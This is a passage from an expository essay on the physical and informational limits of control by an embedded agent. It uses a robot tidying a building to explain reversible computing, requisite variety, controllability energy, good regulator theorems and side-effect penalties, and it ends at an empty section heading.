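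The robot could use this method for the 200 switches. For each setting, it works out whether the lamp is lit, adds one to a tally if it is, undoes the calculation and moves on to the next setting. Counting upwards is also reversible, since each number has only one predecessor. At the end, the robot has to erase only the tally, which is about 200 bits long. Erasing it takes about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so Landauer's bound doesn't rule out the search.

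But the number of settings is the same, and running everything backwards roughly doubles the work, so the robot would now need about 10⁴⁴ years. Even Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, which runs as fast as quantum mechanics allows, would take a century to perform one operation per setting. A quantum computer could use a method that Lov Grover published in 1996 to reduce the number of tests to about 2¹⁰⁰, but these would still take trillions of years at a billion tests per second.

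A reversible step also gives off no heat only if it is infinitely slow, as with the weight that Goldt and Seifert pushed gradually. If each of the 2²⁰⁰ settings still released a millionth of kT ln 2, the search would use as much energy as the Sun puts out in four and a half months. The robot can reduce the heat per setting by slowing down, but it already has far too little time for the search.

Memory is also a problem when a single calculation is very long, such as a simulation of the unknown program on the building's computer. *Reversibility and Adiabatic Computation* points out that Bennett's 1973 method needs no erasures and takes a number of steps proportional to the number in the original calculation, but uses a lot of memory for its records. Other methods save snapshots of the calculation instead of every step. The computer can create or remove a snapshot only while it has the previous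 one, because it recalculates each snapshot from the one before.

*Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing* gives the exact trade-off for this approach. Suppose an ordinary program uses 1,000 bits of memory and runs for about a billion steps. To carry out the same calculation without erasing anything, a computer must store at least 20 snapshots of 1,000 bits, and with 20 it takes over 3,000 times as long. If it can erase 127,000 bits along the way, 15 snapshots are enough. Those erasures would use only 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, so a robot would do better to erase a little than to wait that much longer.

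### Order that is too hard to undo

Bennett's method saves energy by spending more steps. Munson, Kothakonda and colleagues (2024), in *Complexity-constrained quantum thermodynamics*, ask what happens to an agent that can't afford many steps. Their agent has to reset a memory of n qubits, the quantum version of bits, to all zeros. It can do three things:

- reset a qubit whatever state it is in, which costs one unit of work (kT ln 2)
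- let a qubit that is in state zero become random, which yields one unit of work
- apply a gate, an elementary operation on two qubits, which takes no work but counts as one step

Suppose a long series of gates has turned a memory full of zeros into a complicated state. The state has no entropy, because the gates determine it completely. An agent that can apply enough gates can undo the series in reverse order and get the zeros back without doing any work. An agent that can't apply any gates has to reset all n qubits, which takes n units of work, just as if the memory were full of random data.

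For an agent that can apply at most r gates, the work needed lies between these extremes. Munson and colleagues define the complexity entropy of a state, which measures how random it looks to an observer who can use only r gates. They prove that if the agent applies all its gates before doing any resets, the least work it needs is almost exactly the complexity entropy times kT ln 2. If the agent has to succeed with a probability of 99%, their upper and lower bounds on this work differ by about 0.015 kT ln 2.

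Munson and colleagues also calculate how the energy needed to reset a memory changes as random gates scramble it from all zeros. After up to about r gates, the agent can still undo the scrambling, and the complexity entropy is zero. After somewhat more than r⁵ gates, the complexity entropy is provably close to n, so the agent needs nearly the maximum energy. They expect the change to come at about r gates, but they haven't proved this. They also assume that the gates use no energy, while the gates of a real computer give off heat.

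Something similar can happen with ordinary bits. Suppose a program fills a billion bits of the robot's memory with random-looking digits calculated from a secret starting number of 100 bits. The entropy of the memory is at most 100 bits. If the robot could find the starting number, it could recalculate the digits, use them to turn the memory back into zeros, and then erase only 100 bits. But if the program is a good one, there is no known shortcut for finding the starting number, just as with the scrambled code in the electronic lock. There are also too many possibilities to try, so in practice the robot has to erase all billion bits.

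The complexity entropy counts the gates an agent has to apply, but not the effort of finding out which gates those are. If the robot were given a scrambled memory without a list of the gates, it might be unable to undo even a fairly short scrambling. The complexity entropy can therefore understate the energy an agent needs if it has to discover the order in its memory for itself.

The extra heat is tiny, about 3 × 10⁻¹² joules for a billion bits. The robot's lack of computing power matters much more if the hidden order is in the building. If the same program made a lamp flicker, the flashes would look random to the robot, and it could not use the pattern to predict them, however much energy it had for storing observations.

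## How information and energy limit what can be controlled

A robot that knows which variables it influences may still be unable to set them to its target values. It needs information about the current situation to choose the right action, and energy to carry it out. Mathematicians and physicists can calculate the minimum amount of each that it needs.

### The law of requisite variety

Suppose the caretaker leaves a dial at one of six positions, numbered 1 to 6, and the robot can either leave it there or turn it one notch clockwise. If the robot turns the dial only when it is at an odd number, the dial always ends up at 2, 4 or 6. No policy can reduce the number of possible final positions below three. Each of the two responses takes the six starting positions to six different final positions, so at most two starting positions can lead to the same final position.

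The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby stated the general rule, the law of requisite variety, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). If every response takes different disturbances to different outcomes, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. In bits,

H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − H(response)

If the six positions are equally likely, the disturbance has 2.58 bits of entropy and the response has one bit. That leaves 1.58 bits, which is the entropy of three equally likely positions. To bring the dial to 6 every time, the robot needs six responses, from no turn to a turn of five notches.

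The condition about different outcomes matters because a single response can be enough when it doesn't hold. For example, if a peg stops the dial at 6, the robot can turn the dial until it stops.

Ashby's formula leaves out what the robot must know to choose among its responses. Suppose the robot can turn the dial by any number of notches, but its camera shows only whether the position is odd or even. It must then treat 1, 3 and 5 alike, so whichever turn it chooses for them, the dial can end up in any of three positions, depending on where it started. With this camera, the robot does no better with six responses than with two.

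### What a measurement is worth

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, calculated in 2000 how much a measurement can help. (Lloyd is the physicist who worked out how much a kilogram of matter could compute.) Let X be the state of the system before the robot acts, and let C be the state of the controller, including its reading. Let D be the most entropy that any one fixed action could remove from the system, whatever the probabilities of the starting states. A closed-loop controller, which measures before it acts, can then remove at most

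D + I(X; C)

bits of entropy. Each bit of information is therefore worth at most one bit of extra control.

Their original proof used the fact that the entropy of the system, the controller and their environment together stays the same. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, later gave another proof, which goes roughly like this:

1. The system starts with entropy H(X). After the reading, the robot's remaining uncertainty is H(X) − I(X; C) on average.
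2. For any particular reading, the robot carries out one fixed action, which removes at most D bits. So at least H(X) − I(X; C) − D bits remain on average.
3. This is the uncertainty of somebody who knows the reading. Somebody who doesn't know it is at least as uncertain, so the entropy of the system itself can't be lower than this.

The lamp with a toggle button is again equally likely to be on or off, and the robot wants it off. Toggling swaps the two states and leaving the button alone keeps them, so no fixed action removes any entropy, and D is zero. A camera that is wrong one time in ten provides 0.53 bits of information, as before. The robot presses the button whenever the camera shows the lamp on. Afterwards the lamp is on only if the camera was wrong, which happens with probability 0.1, so the lamp's entropy has fallen from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. The robot has removed 0.53 bits, the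 maximum under the theorem.

The definition of D has to cover every possible set of starting probabilities, because a reading can make an action more useful. Suppose a trolley is equally likely to be in any of four rooms, and the robot has two buttons. The first only moves a trolley from room 2 to room 1. The second moves a trolley from room 3 or 4 to room 1, from room 1 to room 3, and from room 2 to room 4. Without a reading, either button removes half a bit of uncertainty. If the robot learns from a one-bit reading whether the trolley is in rooms 1–2 or rooms 3–4, it can always bring the trolley to room 1, which removes two bits. That is more than the half bit removed without a reading plus the one bit gained from it. But D is one bit here, because the first button removes a full bit when the trolley is equally likely to be in room 1 or room 2.

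### Repeated readings and unstable systems

The theorem covers a single reading followed by a single action. Cao and Feito (2012) point out in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* that when a controller measures and acts repeatedly, only new information reduces the entropy further. If the robot looks at the lamp twice before acting and the camera's errors are independent, the second look adds 0.21 bits, because it partly repeats the first. If a smudge on the lens causes the same error both times, the second look adds nothing.

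New information may not help an agent choose its next action. Suppose a robot reads a lamp's state twice, and each reading has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. When the readings agree, the robot can be more confident. When they disagree, it has to guess, and overall it still gets the lamp wrong 10% of the time. With a third reading, it can go with the majority, which is wrong only 2.8% of the time.

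Some systems can be controlled only with a constant supply of information. Suppose a robot has to keep a trolley near the top of a hill, and the trolley's distance from the top doubles every second unless the robot pushes it. If the robot knows the trolley's position to within a metre, a second later it knows the position only to within two metres. One bit of information about which half of that range the trolley is in brings the uncertainty back to a metre, and the robot can then choose a push that keeps the trolley near the top. If the robot gets less than one bit per second on average, its uncertainty keeps growing until the trolley rolls away.

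Touchette and Lloyd applied the same reasoning to the logistic map, a chaotic formula in which each number determines the next. In their simulation, a controller made small adjustments that held the numbers close to 0.74 for a hundred steps. When they switched it off, the chaos returned at once. The minimum number of bits the controller needs per step equals the rate at which the system amplifies small differences, measured in doublings per step.

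By Givental's estimate, errors in an air molecule's path grow tenfold with each collision, and the molecule collides five billion times per second. Correcting for that growth takes about 3.3 bits of information per collision. Waving an arm influences all the molecules in a room, but keeping just one of them on a chosen path would take about 17 billion bits per second.

### Measuring and forcing

An agent can therefore influence many variables at once, but the number of bits it can control is limited by what it can measure or force. Suppose a robot is in a room with 1,000 lamps, each equally likely to be on or off, and each with its own toggle button. The robot can influence every lamp. If it can see only ten lamps before acting, it can remove at most ten bits of entropy, which is enough to turn those ten off. It could use the ten bits differently, for instance to make lamps 1 and 2 match.

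If the lamps have ordinary switches, where down always means off, the robot can turn off all 1,000 in the dark. Forcing a lamp into one state like this is the same kind of operation as erasing a bit, so Landauer's bound applies.

The information doesn't have to come from the robot's own sensors. If the caretaker gives it a correct list of which lamps are on, the list counts towards I(X; C) just as a camera image would.

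Removing entropy is only part of control. A lamp glued in the "on" position has no entropy, but the robot doesn't control it. Touchette and Lloyd describe the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite of control. Their theorem limits how well an agent can bring an uncertain system to a chosen state. Empowerment is closer to a measure of how many options the agent has when it already knows the state, which the theorem doesn't limit.

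### Why perfect control is impossible

So far the robot's switches have worked perfectly, but no physical device can force a system into a state with complete certainty. Taranto, Bakhshinezhad and colleagues (2021), in *Landauer vs. Nernst*, calculate what it would take to bring a quantum system to one perfectly definite state, which is equivalent to cooling it to absolute zero. They find that at least one of three resources has to be unlimited:

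- energy
- time, measured as the number of separate operations
- control complexity, which depends on how many energy levels of the cooling machine the agent has to couple to the system, and how finely it has to tune them

The trade-off is easiest to see with one qubit that is equally likely to be in state 0 or state 1. The robot can reset it to 0 by swapping its state with that of a second qubit, whose state 1 has more energy than its state 0. At a given temperature, the second qubit is nearly always in state 0 if this energy gap is large. For an error probability of one in a million, the gap has to be about 13.8 kT, and the swap takes 6.9 kT of work. This is ten times Landauer's bound, and a perfect reset would need an infinite gap.

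The robot can save energy by using a series of qubits with gradually increasing gaps. With ten equal steps up to the same final gap, it uses about 1.1 kT in total. With 100 steps it uses 0.73 kT, slightly above Landauer's bound of 0.69 kT. The robot could also combine all 100 swaps into a single step that acts on all the qubits together, but that operation is far more complex. A perfect result at exactly Landauer's bound requires either infinitely many steps or infinite complexity.

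An agent that can draw energy only from a heat source is more limited. Taranto and colleagues prove that it can't reach a perfectly definite state with limited time and complexity, however much heat it uses. If its heat source has a finite temperature, it can't reach Landauer's bound either.

This matters little for a robot that tolerates a tiny error. Reducing the error from one in a million to one in 10¹⁰⁰ requires an energy gap about 17 times as large, still less than 10⁻¹⁸ joules. The result is another reason to define control with a required probability, as "manageability" does.

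### Networks that are controllable only in theory

The energy needed for control can be enormous when an agent has to act on some variables through others. *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo, 2013) gives a simple example. Suppose 50 lamps form a chain. The agent sets only the first lamp, and at each step, each later lamp takes on half the brightness its predecessor had at the step before. Kalman's test shows that the agent can bring the 50 lamps to any combination of values. But to give the last lamp a brightness of 1, it has to set the first to 2⁴⁹, about 560 trillion.

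Control engineers usually define the energy of an input as the sum of its squared values, which is not necessarily measured in joules. For the chain of 50 lamps, the energy is 4⁴⁹, or about 3 × 10²⁹, and each additional lamp multiplies it by four. A robot with limited power may therefore be able to usefully control only the first ten or twenty lamps.

Adding inputs can greatly reduce the energy needed. If the robot can also act directly on every fifth lamp after the first, no lamp is more than four steps from an input. The energy for the hardest target of a given size is then 4⁴ = 256, however long the chain is. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of stable networks with a fixed number of inputs, the energy for the hardest target grows exponentially with the size of the network. In some networks, it stays constant if the number of inputs grows in proportion to the size.

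Controlling a system faster also takes more energy. *Controlling complex networks* (Yan, Ren and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a network of 20 nodes controlled by one input. When the time allowed is short, halving it doubles the energy needed for the easiest starting state but multiplies the energy needed for the hardest one by about 2³⁶, or 70 billion. In some networks, the energy for the hardest state never falls below a certain amount, however much time is allowed.

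The robot may also be unable to calculate the right input. Sun and Motter (2013), in *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control*, simulated random networks that pass Kalman's test with a single input and used the standard formula to compute inputs for reaching a chosen state. Rounding errors ruined the calculation every time when there were few inputs, but it nearly always succeeded when inputs acted on more than about 20% of the nodes. Calculating with more digits hardly reduces this percentage in large networks, because the number of digits needed keeps growing as the number of inputs falls.

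They also found that the route to a nearby state can be extremely long. Suppose a tank fills while a lever is to the right of centre and drains while the lever is to the left. If the lever is far to the right, the robot has to move it past the centre to lower the water by even a millimetre. A large network can require many such detours at once. In networks of 100 nodes with 15 inputs, the average route to a target 0.01 away was about 100,000 long. A robot that measured the network along the way could correct some of its rounding errors, but it would still need at least the minimum energy.

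These problems also occur in real networks. *The paradox of controlling complex networks* (2015) reports that most of those tested are controllable in theory but take enormous energy to control. The energy grows exponentially with the length of the longest chains the inputs must act through, and adding inputs along those chains reduces it.

But these figures are all for bringing every variable to a chosen value, which an agent rarely needs to do. According to *Energy Scaling of Targeted Optimal Control of Complex Networks* (2016), the minimum energy falls exponentially as the number of targeted variables decreases. The way the network is connected can also help. *Prevalence and scalable control of localized networks* (Motter 2022) describes a property called locality that makes control practical in large networks, even nonlinear ones. Its examples include a power grid and the spread of epidemics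 by air travel.

### Worlds in which any region can be controlled

The results so far describe limits on control within a given system. In 2010, the physicist Dominik Janzing asked whether the laws of a world could allow complete control of any part of it. He considered cellular automata, a family of grid worlds that includes the Game of Life. He called an automaton physically universal if, for every finite region and every operation on its contents, someone could set the cells outside the region so that the automaton then performs the operation by itself. The operation might be to clear the region, or to replace whatever pattern it contains with its mirror image.

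The Game of Life doesn't have this property. Suppose a region contains a 5 × 5 block of live cells, and compare it with the same block with a dead cell at its centre. In Life, a live cell dies if it has more than three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life only if it has exactly three. After one step, the middle nine cells are therefore dead in both cases, and all the other cells also match, whatever is outside the block. So no surroundings could make Life carry out the operation "clear the region if the centre is alive, and otherwise fill it".

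In *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton* (2015), the computer scientist Luke Schaeffer showed that suitable worlds exist by constructing one. His two-dimensional automaton is reversible, so it never loses information. If the cells around a region are empty, the region's contents move outwards. Machinery further away can catch them, compute the result of the operation and send a new pattern back into the region.

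The builder of this machinery has to know the rule and the size of the region, and has to control every cell outside the region that could interfere. The builder doesn't need to know what is in the region, because the same machinery works for all possible contents. This is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, because the machinery gets all the information it needs by catching the contents. If the operation clears the region, that information has to remain somewhere outside it.

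An embedded agent is in a much weaker position, because it is smaller than its surroundings and can't prepare them all in advance. Physical universality shows that the laws of a world can allow any finite region to be controlled, but not that an agent inside that world could build the necessary machinery. No one could control the whole world this way, because nothing would be left outside it to do the controlling.

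### A small pattern in a large unknown region

In *Agency in Conway's Game of Life* (2021), Alex Flint asked a question closer to the agent's situation. In a Life grid of 10³⁰ × 10³⁰ cells, a builder chooses the starting pattern in one corner of 10²⁰ × 10²⁰ cells, and all the other cells start at random. Could some pattern in the corner make the whole grid look like a smiling face after 10⁶⁰ steps?

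The builder knows the rule and that the other cells are random, but not which of them are alive. The pattern can get information about them only by interacting with its surroundings. The pattern has only one cell for every 10²⁰ in the grid.

In a reversible world, entropy would rule this out. The random cells contain about 10⁶⁰ bits, and a reversible rule on a closed grid can't destroy any of them. A grid with 60% of cells alive in the bright parts of the face and 40% in the dark parts can hold at most 0.97 × 10⁶⁰ bits. The 10⁴⁰ cells that the builder chose could absorb only 10⁴⁰ of the excess bits, which is far too few. At best, the bright and dark parts would differ by about one live cell in ten billion.

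Life isn't reversible, so this argument doesn't apply to it. An isolated live cell dies, as does an isolated pair, and the empty cells left behind don't show which was there. Most of a random grid soon settles into scattered debris on its own. In Touchette and Lloyd's terms, the rule itself can remove a lot of entropy, so the pattern might not need to measure every cell it clears. The pattern could also work on one small area at a time, reusing its memory for each. Flint's time limit allows one step for every cell in the grid.

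Survival may be the hard part, because moving debris from the random region could hit the pattern and destroy it before it has built any defences. Clearing away one piece of debris can also set off a reaction that creates more. Nobody is known to have designed a pattern that solves these problems or proved that none exists.

Because the known microscopic laws of physics are reversible in the relevant sense, a robot that tidies a building can put every lamp and chair in order only by transferring entropy to something else, usually by heating the air outside.

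## Control and planning with an incomplete list

A robot with work to do has to plan before it knows everything it can influence. The list of variables it plans with leaves out some that it can influence and may include others that it can't.

### What mistakes in the list cost

If the list leaves out a useful variable, the robot misses an opportunity. Suppose it has to warm an office before nine o'clock. A switch by the door starts the boiler, but the office takes an hour to warm up, so the robot has never connected the switch with the warmth and carries electric heaters up the stairs instead.

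If the list leaves out a variable that people care about, the robot may do damage without noticing. Suppose it darkens a corridor by turning off a circuit that also powers the canteen's refrigerator. By the next morning the food has gone off, but the robot's model doesn't include the refrigerator, so in the model the plan succeeded.

If the list includes a variable the robot doesn't influence, the robot wastes effort. A robot that thinks its switch turns on the caretaker's radio may interrupt other work to flip that switch at eight every morning.

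Missing an opportunity does little harm if the robot knows another good way to do the job, while a side effect can do far more harm than the job does good. The robot should therefore require less evidence to guard against a side effect than to rely on an action. It should treat even a suspected effect on the refrigerator as real before turning off a circuit, but confirm that a switch works before planning its mornings around it. It can apply both standards by keeping one list of everything it might influence and another of what it has confirmed.

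### Bounding the list from both sides

A causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another if the first directly affects the second. Suppose a switch turns on an electric heater and also opens a window. The heater and the window both affect the room temperature. The heater also affects the electricity meter, as does the caretaker's radio. This gives six variables and six arrows:

- switch → heater
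- switch → window
- heater → temperature
- window → temperature
- heater → meter
- radio → meter

The robot starts at the switch and follows the arrows to the heater, the window, the temperature and the meter. No path leads to the radio, so the switch doesn't influence it. This method uses each arrow at most once, so a graph with a million arrows takes about a millisecond at a billion steps per second.

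If the graph contains every direct effect, the robot reaches everything the switch influences, but it may also reach variables the switch doesn't influence. Suppose the heater warms the room by 6 degrees, and the open window cools it by half the difference between 20 degrees and the outdoor temperature. When it is 8 degrees outdoors, the window cools the room by 6 degrees, and the two effects cancel.

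| Variable | Do arrows lead there from the switch? | Effect of the switch at 8 degrees outdoors | Effect at 14 degrees outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater | yes | turns on | turns on |
| Window | yes | opens | opens |
| Meter | yes | runs faster | runs faster |
| Temperature | yes | none | 3 degrees warmer |
| Radio | no | none | none |

A robot that experiments only on an 8-degree day confirms that it can influence the heater, the window and the meter. The temperature remains in the gap between the two lists, though it belongs on the full list because the switch changes it in other weather. The robot can discover this by waiting for a warmer day, or by holding the window shut while it flips the switch, which makes the room 6 degrees warmer. It can therefore use the gap to choose its next experiments.

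Engineers often design systems in which effects cancel exactly, though this would rarely happen if chance determined the strength of every effect. A good thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees whatever else heats or cools it, so a robot that watches only the temperature may conclude that none of its switches affects the room.

This method can be fast even though finding out what a switch influences is NP-hard, because it follows the arrows without considering what the components in between compute. For example, arrows can lead from a switch to a lamp that never lights because the conditions for lighting it are contradictory.

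The outer list also depends on the graph. One missing arrow can hide a real effect, while a graph that includes every collision between air molecules has arrows from the robot's arm to almost everything. Leaving out weak effects makes the list short enough to use, but the robot can then no longer be certain that the list is complete.

### Effects that somebody has declared in advance

Designers can avoid part of this problem by deciding which parts of a system may affect one another. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) describes a way to calculate influence among AI agents in a company's computer systems. Each agent has a list of permitted actions, such as reading a report or approving a payment. A graph of possible influence can have an arrow from agent U to agent V if U may write to something that V may read. It can have arrows in both directions if the two can exchange messages,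 because even a reply to an order can influence the agent that gave it.

With n agents and at most m permitted actions each, the calculation compares at most n(n − 1)m² pairs of actions. Following the arrows then takes on the order of n³ steps at most. For 100 agents with 50 actions each, an ordinary computer can compare the roughly 25 million pairs and take the further million or so steps in seconds.

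Parisel keeps an arrow from one agent to another only if its "influence potential" reaches a threshold chosen by the company. The potential measures how far apart the two agents' resources are in the company's hierarchy, weighted by how sensitive those resources are. It doesn't measure how strongly one agent affects the other. In Parisel's example, one agent decides whether a release may go ahead and another reads the decision. Their resources belong to the same division, so the potential is only 0.014, below the threshold of 0.219. The graph therefore leaves out the arrow, although a separate check on approvals still covers this pair.

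With a threshold of zero, the graph keeps every arrow and gives an outer bound on influence through the declared channels. It would still miss influence through undeclared channels, such as two agents slowing each other down because they share a processor. Parisel also warns that the model does not represent time or the order of actions, so it may overestimate or underestimate the risk.

The calculation is fast partly because the permissions are fixed. In 1976 Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved that if agents can create new objects and pass on permissions, no algorithm can determine in every case whether an agent could ever acquire a given permission.

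### The good regulator theorem

Some controllers work with very little knowledge. A thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets too cold, whether the cause is an open window or a frosty night. It needs a thermometer and a working heater, but it doesn't need a list of the things that can cool the room.

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, call this error-controlled regulation. Its disadvantage is that the regulator responds only after something has gone wrong. Their example is a cow, whose brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat when the blood cools. Nerves in the cow's skin improve on this by detecting cold air before it cools the blood.

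Their theorem is about a regulator whose response R can depend on the state S of the system. Together, R and S determine the outcome. A regulator is optimal if the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible. According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state. The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes gives one response to a state and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes.
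2. By using one response more often and the other less, it could make the likelier outcome even likelier. This would lower the entropy, which is impossible because the regulator is already optimal.
3. So all the responses it gives to any one state lead to the same outcome. It can keep one of them and drop the others.

Conant and Ashby count such a regulator as a model because its responses are a function of the system's states. For the six-position dial from the law of requisite variety, the function is "turn by 6 minus the position", which reflects something about the dial. But if the robot wants a lamp off, and the lamp is off whenever its switch is down, the simplest optimal response is "down" in every state. This also counts as a model, even though it contains no information about the lamp.

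Conant and Ashby also concede that more complicated regulators can be just as good without being models. John Wentworth writes in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that he may never have seen a mathematics paper with a more misleading title and summary. Thobani argues in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024) that the definition covers systems that use no internal model, so the theorem is not evidence that agents need one.

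Wentworth's repair adds a memory and a delay. Suppose the robot inspects the building in the morning, takes notes, and learns only at noon which of many tasks it has to do. After the inspection, it should assign a probability to each possible state of the building. Call these probabilities its assessment. If every two different assessments would call for different actions in at least one possible task, the notes have to preserve the whole assessment. Such notes are much closer to a model in the ordinary sense, but the model only has to cover the states that matter to the possible tasks, and it can leave the robot very uncertain about them. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* also drops the assumption that the regulator knows the state of its environment, and proves a version for a regulator with imperfect knowledge.

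In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) consider agents that sense and act repeatedly. They call an agent a good regulator if, from some starting point, it keeps itself and its environment within a chosen set of good states forever. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently.

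For example, suppose a thermostat controls a room that warms by one degree per step when the heating is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. The thermostat switches the heating off at 21 degrees and on at 19. If it starts with the heating on at 19 degrees, four situations repeat: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the temperature is 19 or 20, and "off" as the belief that it is 20 or 21.

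These beliefs can be trivial. Virgo and colleagues point out that their theorem applies even to a doorstop, whose only state an observer can interpret as a permanent belief that the door is in one of the good positions. They stress that the beliefs depend partly on the observer's choices, so the theorem can't show how much information an agent must have.

### What capable agents have to know

An agent needs to know more about its environment if it has to adapt to changes. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes the best decision after any of a large set of interventions on its environment, such as fixing a variable at some value. They prove that, for almost all tasks of the kind they study, these decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal graph of the variables that affect the agent's score, along with their probabilities.

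For example, suppose the robot scores a point for correctly announcing whether an office is occupied. Normally the office is occupied with probability p. Somebody then tells the robot that, with probability q, they will make sure it is occupied. The probability that it is occupied is now q + (1 − q)p, and the robot should announce "occupied" once this exceeds ½. If the robot changes its announcement at q = 0.375, an observer can work out that p = 0.2.

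If the agent's decisions are only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causal links. The theorem also excludes tasks in which the agent's decision affects its score through the environment, so it covers forecasting whether an office will be occupied but not heating the office. The reconstructed model therefore need not include any effects of the agent's own actions. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up that, judging by its title, claims to extend the result to the excluded tasks.

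The effects of actions are the subject of Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent sees the current state completely and that it can get from any state to any other. The agent receives goals with up to n steps, and on each goal its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. An observer who knows what the agent would do for each goal can then estimate the probability P that an action leads from one given state to another. The error is at most

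√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof uses choices between two goals. Suppose the robot will press a button 100 times and can aim for the lamp to light either more than k times or at most k times. It should choose "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. If it switches when k is about 30, each press probably lights the lamp about 30% of the time.

With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error for an effect with probability ½ is at most 0.075. For an effect with probability 0.001, the bound is about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore stay within this bound while ignoring the effect completely. This matters if, for example, the effect is a heater starting a fire once in a thousand uses. To guarantee an error of at most half the true probability, the agent would have to handle goals with almost 9,000 steps.

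Agents that only have to reach their goals in the next step don't need such a model. Richens and colleagues prove that even the best decisions for these goals put no useful limits on the probabilities. They also recovered a fairly accurate model from agents with longer goals in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Each agent failed completely at some of its goals, which suggests that good average performance can be enough to recover a model.

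None of these theorems requires a complete model of the world. The good regulator theorem and its version for embodied agents allow trivial models, Richens and Everitt's result covers only what affects the score, and Richens and colleagues' result allows errors that can hide rare effects. However, under the bound in that last result, an agent that could handle goals of any length, even with a high failure rate, would need arbitrarily accurate probabilities for every transition in its environment. An embedded agent can't store such a model unless its world is very regular, so it can't be competent at every possible goal. It can still be competent at many goals that depend on only a few objects, such as lamps and doors. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, as embedded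 agents usually do.

### Planning with a partial model

A small agent can save memory by coarse-graining. Instead of recording every molecule of air in a room, the robot can store a temperature, a pressure and a few other numbers. Wentworth proposes keeping the variables that carry information over a distance, since noise destroys most other details along the way. Suppose a row of relays passes on whether a lamp is lit, and each relay makes a mistake one time in ten. The message contains 0.53 bits of information about the lamp after one relay, and about 0.008 bits after ten. Information about heat survives better because energy doesn't disappear when molecules collide, so a thermometer in the next room responds to how warm this room is but not to where each molecule was.

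But the robot's own actions can make such a summary misleading. One average temperature describes a room well while the air circulates. If the robot pushes a cupboard in front of the vent, a corner full of paper may overheat while the average looks normal.

The robot can also store the rules of its model and work out particular consequences only when it needs them. To find out what affects lamp 7, it can trace the wires back from that lamp and ignore the rest of the building. Its model of itself can likewise refer to the robot's program instead of containing a complete copy. This saves time and memory, but the robot has to ask the right questions. If it never checks whether the refrigerator is on the corridor's circuit, it could cut the refrigerator's power and spoil the food, even though it has the wiring diagram.

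Deciding what to work out also takes time. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed judging an agent by its whole program instead of by each action. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program on the same machine would do better on average in the same environment. If a robot has one second to light a lamp, a program that takes a tenth of a second and finds the right switch nine times in ten is better than one that always finds it but takes ten seconds. They also defined a weaker standard, which allows a program to need a machine faster by some constant factor to match the best program on large problems.

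Bounded optimality is an achievable standard, since any finite set of programs has a best one. But finding that program may be extremely hard, because there are about 10³⁰¹ programs of 1,000 bits. The best program also depends on which environments the designer expects. One that does best across most buildings may ignore a variable that is important in a particular building.

Exploration can add missing variables to the list. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, proposes that an agent should divide a limited budget among observing, acting and thinking, and reward itself when its predictions improve. If learning how a lamp works reduces the robot's average prediction error from 1 bit to 0.2 bits, the robot earns a reward of 0.8. A television showing random noise keeps surprising the robot but earns it no reward, because its predictions never improve. Csaky presents this as a research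 programme with hypotheses to test, and notes that an agent may be able to predict something it cannot control. The reward also cannot guide the robot in opening a safe that gives no feedback until the whole code is right. And the robot may have to cause a harmful effect to discover it.

Side-effect penalties are meant to make an agent cautious without requiring a list of everything it might damage. Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, penalises an agent for making states unreachable that it could have reached if it had done nothing. Suppose a vase is either whole or broken and a box is either upstairs or downstairs. While the vase is whole, a robot can reach all four states. After breaking the vase, it can reach only two, so in the simplest version the penalty is 2/4. Moving the box incurs no penalty, since the robot can move it back.

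The penalty is zero for damage that the robot's description of the world leaves out. If its states don't include the vase, breaking the vase doesn't change which states it can reach. In its simplest version, the penalty is also zero for harm that the robot could undo, such as turning off the heating on a winter night. In a large building, working out which states the robot can reach may take far too long, because this is the planning problem that Bylander proved PSPACE-complete.

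Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed in 2019, instead uses a set of extra goals. It compares how well the agent could achieve each goal after an action and after doing nothing, and penalises any difference. If one goal is to have flowers in the vase, breaking the vase reduces the robot's ability to achieve it. The penalty also applies to gains, so it discourages the robot from taking a master key that opens every room. The goals don't have to reflect what people care about. In a 2020 test on SafeLife, a video game based on the Game of Life, one randomly generated goal was enough to prevent many side effects.

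This works only if the damage changes what the agent could achieve. If the robot moves furniture all night and keeps the caretaker awake, its ability to achieve its own goals may stay the same, and the penalty for the noise is then zero.

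## What the limits imply about the physical basis of agency

So far we have assumed that the robot is an agent. But its arm obeys the same physical laws as the lamps, and those laws don't include choices. Physicists and philosophers disagree about what makes some physical systems agents. Their proposals include the flow of heat, information that helps a system survive, and limits on prediction. The answer affects the full list of what an agent can influence, because that list depends on what counts as the agent and as one of its actions.

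### Choosing uses up order

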